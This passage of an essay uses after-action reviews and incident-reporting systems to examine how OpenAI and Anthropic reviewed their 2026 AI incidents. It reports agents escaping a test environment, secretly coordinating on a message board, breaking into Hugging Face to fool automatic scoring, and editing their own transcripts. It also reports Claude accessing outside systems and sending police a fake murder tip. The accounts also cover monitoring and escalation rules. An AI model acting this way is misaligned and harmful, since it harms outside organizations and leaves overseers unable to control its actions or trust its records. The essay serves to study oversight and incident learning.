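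The worry had surfaced months before these charges, when New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) broadcast a report on a different fire, which killed two firefighters and led to a manslaughter investigation of the incident commander. One Forest Service manager complained of needing liability insurance after 33 years on the job, while a spokesman said that employees who followed the rules had nothing to fear. The same report, on WUWF (2006), attributes the tougher scrutiny partly to pressure from the families of firefighters who had died. The families' demand for scrutiny is fair, and no system of candid reporting can simply ignore it.

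*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. It also cites research showing that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. This is a particular risk for postmortems, which are useful only if someone writes them down.

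### Reports that people can manage

People who are willing to report may still lack the time, or may not know which incidents to report. Wei and Heim found this problem in US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. The overlap makes the data hard to combine, and the heavy filing burden discourages reporting. If the threshold for reporting is too low, trivial reports can also bury the useful ones.

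People are more likely to evade rules that are vague or badly written. Some state laws did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, so companies did not report these thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption keys. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

Small conveniences make reporting easier. NASA has separate forms for pilots, cabin crew, mechanics and others, and the paper versions are pre-addressed and postage-paid. Google asks its teams whether postmortems take too much work and has tools that fill in part of the document automatically. AI developers already log much of what their systems do, so they could easily automate part of their postmortems too, leaving their engineers more time for questions that can't be answered from the logs.

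### Designs for AI incident reporting

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare, to see which designs might suit AI. They observe that few systems both help people learn and hold them accountable, because people are reluctant to admit mistakes to an organization that might fine them. They propose separate systems for the two purposes. According to a longer 2025 version of the study, the FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers.

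Their advice on anonymity depends on who is reporting. Individuals who fear retaliation may need it, and so may outsiders who find a fault in someone else's system. Companies reporting under a legal duty usually give their names, at least to the agency that receives the report. An engineer at an AI lab and the lab itself would therefore need different channels. But removing the engineer's name may not be enough to hide their identity, because only a handful of people may have worked on a given training run.

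They suggest that governments and industry bodies accept near-miss reports from employees, users and outside experts, either through a dedicated system or alongside reports of actual harm. Near misses are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, and safety researchers broadly agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

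Mandatory reporting suits the most serious harms. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim favor a quick first notice, with details to follow once the company has investigated. A legal duty to report can also change behavior. Mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about 10%. By November 2025, China, the EU, South Korea and California had adopted some form of mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. But mandates don't capture most near misses and hidden flaws, so Wei and Heim would add voluntary channels.

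They doubt that those channels can simply copy ASRS. NASA runs a similar system for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and the harm their products cause can occur in almost any industry. The FAA runs another of its voluntary programs with labor unions, which barely exist in AI.

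## How OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed their 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, running commands and using software. Nobody at OpenAI had intended the attack, and it did not affect customer data, according to OpenAI's technical report. But several OpenAI employees had seen warning signs in the weeks before.

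### What OpenAI's staff knew

Many of the agents had separate tasks and no permission to communicate. In May, some began leaving notes on an internal server, and other agents found the notes and replied, using the server as a message board. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet, which they should not have been able to access. This was already an incident because the agents had broken a safety limit.

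On June 27 a security monitor flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and found that the agents in it were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue, and OpenAI has not explained why. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and use security flaws, so the staff may have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working as planned.

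The agents used the server so heavily that it crashed late on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weakness they had found and rebuilt the server. Testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), acknowledges that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. By July 8 the agents had regained internet access and had a new message board.

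The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On July 19, another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own network. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on July 20 and contacted Hugging Face, which had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

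An AAR on July 6 might have caught the problem. Answering the first question would have established that the agents were supposed to work alone. The second would have given the June 27 responders a reason to describe the message board, since they had seen it in the same test. The organizers might not have thought to invite the late-May team, because its sighting was more than a month old and apparently came from model training. An AAR brings together people who took part in the same event, so a company also needs a shared record that staff can search, like Google's collection of postmortems, to connect events that different teams saw weeks apart.

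### The two reviews of August 26

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, after the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings of the investigation. The report reconstructs the agents' actions in detail, often to the minute, and looks for causes in the way OpenAI trained and tested them. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved any of 198 tasks among the 898 in ExploitGym. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some may have been impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes how training had also rewarded some agents for cheating. A blameless postmortem looks for causes like these because they could lead the next model to behave in the same way.

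On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research published an outside review. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it into accepting their answers. This corrected a common explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had already worked out how to produce those answers.

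Two METR staff members and one from Redwood did the work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They learned only on the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of everything an agent did and the reasoning it wrote. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

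The review concentrated on July 7 to 13. OpenAI had set the formal start date at June 26, but nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the events in May, the attack on OpenAI's own network and the company's investigation process. The reviewers could therefore explain what roughly 1,200 agents had discussed on the board, but not why the on-call staff had let the test continue. An Army observer/controller with the same limits would be able to interview the opposing force but not the unit under review.

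OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Unlike an Army observer/controller, who does not need a unit's permission to come back, METR knew that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. METR says this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its findings.

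OpenAI's own report could have covered the staff's decisions, but it says little about them. It states that one team saw the message board and that the leaders did not know about it, but not what the team thought of it or whom it told. Critics have complained that the report includes none of the employees' reasoning. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI also left out the instructions it gave the agents.

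OpenAI had reasons to be cautious about its staff. A blameless postmortem also protects individuals, but it records what they believed at the time. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," and it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents when it published the report.

### The 30-minute rule

Most of OpenAI's changes concern security and training, but some address escalation, which means reporting a warning sign to someone with the authority to stop the work. The company has expanded its use of automated monitors that read the agents' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, who can then end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

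Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the test unless someone can show that the alert is false. On June 27, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The responders had already confirmed that the message board was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the test if the alert counted as severe.

In August, OpenAI was still developing the list of behaviors that require escalation, including unauthorized communication between agents, and had not settled who decides when to stop a test and when to restart it. It was also building a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond. Until these parts are in place, the escalation rule depends partly on the same kind of judgment that failed in June.

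OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a test on a new incident, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the attack to improve the monitoring. A related form of monitoring, mandatory for OpenAI's most capable training runs, adds about 20% to the computing cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

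### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

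The researchers dispute this. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job and that OpenAI gave no further details.

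Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what the three did. A company can have good reasons to enforce confidentiality even during a safety review, but employees need to know in advance what they may tell an outside investigator. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. No public evidence shows whether staff have since reported fewer problems.

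### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic reviewed several smaller incidents involving its Claude models. On July 30 it disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the four known cases again and no others as severe.

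All four had the same cause. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error connected Claude to the real internet, although the instructions told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. As with OpenAI's impossible tasks, the way people set up the test explains much of what happened. Anthropic has since installed a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

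Another case came from the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute published its report on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on October 23, alongside an independent report.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, covers less serious behavior. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and notified the government agencies whose websites were involved.

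On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through an online form. The model was making up and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including one about the homicide, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions."

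The Philadelphia police department's system marked the model's fake murder tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The department still criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This also deals with similar gaps that nobody has noticed yet, which adding forms to the list of forbidden actions would not have done.

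### How the reviews compare with an AAR

Neither company described its review as an AAR, and some parts of an AAR would not show up in a published report. "Unknown" in the table means the information is not public.

| Element of an AAR | OpenAI's Hugging Face incident | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Objective record | Detailed logs, with small gaps and some tampering by agents | Transcripts, though the first search missed one case |
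| Participants' own accounts | Agents' written reasoning; staff accounts unknown | Models' transcripts; staff accounts unknown |
| Outside facilitator | METR and Redwood Research, for the agents' behavior only | Independent report on the UK test; METR to receive transcripts of cybersecurity tests; unknown for the police tip |
| Speed | Disclosure two days after the July 19 alert; full report five weeks later | Two months to report the police tip; about seven months to find the January case |
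| Separation from discipline | Unknown | Unknown |
| Follow-through | 30-minute rule announced; escalation triggers unfinished in August; results unknown | Blocking monitor installed and live internet access turned off; results unknown |

Both companies did best on the objective record, which the Army spent decades and millions of dollars trying to get. The agents' transcripts even include a running account of their reasoning, which laser data could never provide. But reviewers cannot fully trust the transcripts, because agents have sometimes edited them, which soldiers at the National Training Center could not do to the record of who had shot them. METR found that agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts it checked, leaving some of the agents' actions misreported.

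The largest gap in these reports is in the staff's accounts. Staff may have spoken candidly in private, and OpenAI's continuing review may cover what they said. For now, another AI company can learn far more from the reports about how the agents behaved than about how their human supervisors made decisions.

### Does the method transfer?

One argument for using AARs at AI companies is that a model evaluation closely resembles a military exercise. Staff plan it in advance, set a task and a standard, and can run it again, and the software keeps a log. Evaluations also have natural stopping points, such as the two days in July when OpenAI had halted its cybersecurity tests. A short discussion would have taken little of that time.

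One objection is that AI research is less well understood than the fields these practices come from. A tank company can compare its performance with established doctrine, and it will probably face similar terrain next time. AI researchers often cannot say with confidence why a model did something, or whether the next one will do it too. OpenAI notes that agents can behave in new ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The repairs of early July, for example, closed the weakness that responders had found, but the agents used different ones within days.

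This objection is strong for the question of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but much weaker for why a warning from late May never reached the people who restarted the tests in July. That was a failure of communication between colleagues, which is also common in armies and software companies, and people can discuss it without a theory of how AI models work.

An AI company also has to find an incident before it can review it, which is difficult at its scale. Everyone in an Army exercise knows that it took place and when it ended. Anthropic could not review the false police tip until someone noticed it, and the company now has hundreds of millions of transcripts to search. Anthropic and METR both relied on AI to do much of the reading, but Anthropic's first search missed a case, and METR described its AI assistants as often unreliable. An AI company therefore needs good monitoring before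 an after-action review can help with events like these.

Even at the Army's training centers, many reviews turned into lectures. If an AI company required a review after every test, people could easily end up filling in a form without thinking. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published enough about its internal meetings to show whether those meetings are open discussions.

Publication brings legal and commercial risks. In the week that OpenAI released its report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the incident, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios. METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. Anthropic left out the names of affected organizations and some details, partly to avoid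 exposing weaknesses in their systems.

These risks give a company more reason to be careful about what it publishes than to avoid holding the review, because most of an AAR is a private conversation. A court may still demand any notes.

Published proposals for AI companies tend to be broader than an AAR. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log cases of agent misbehavior systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, paying particular attention to what drove the agents. Wei and Heim's proposal for near-miss reports would bring in more cases from employees and outsiders. Companies could supplement both with an AAR, in which the staff who ran the test would explain what they saw, what they thought it meant and whom they told.
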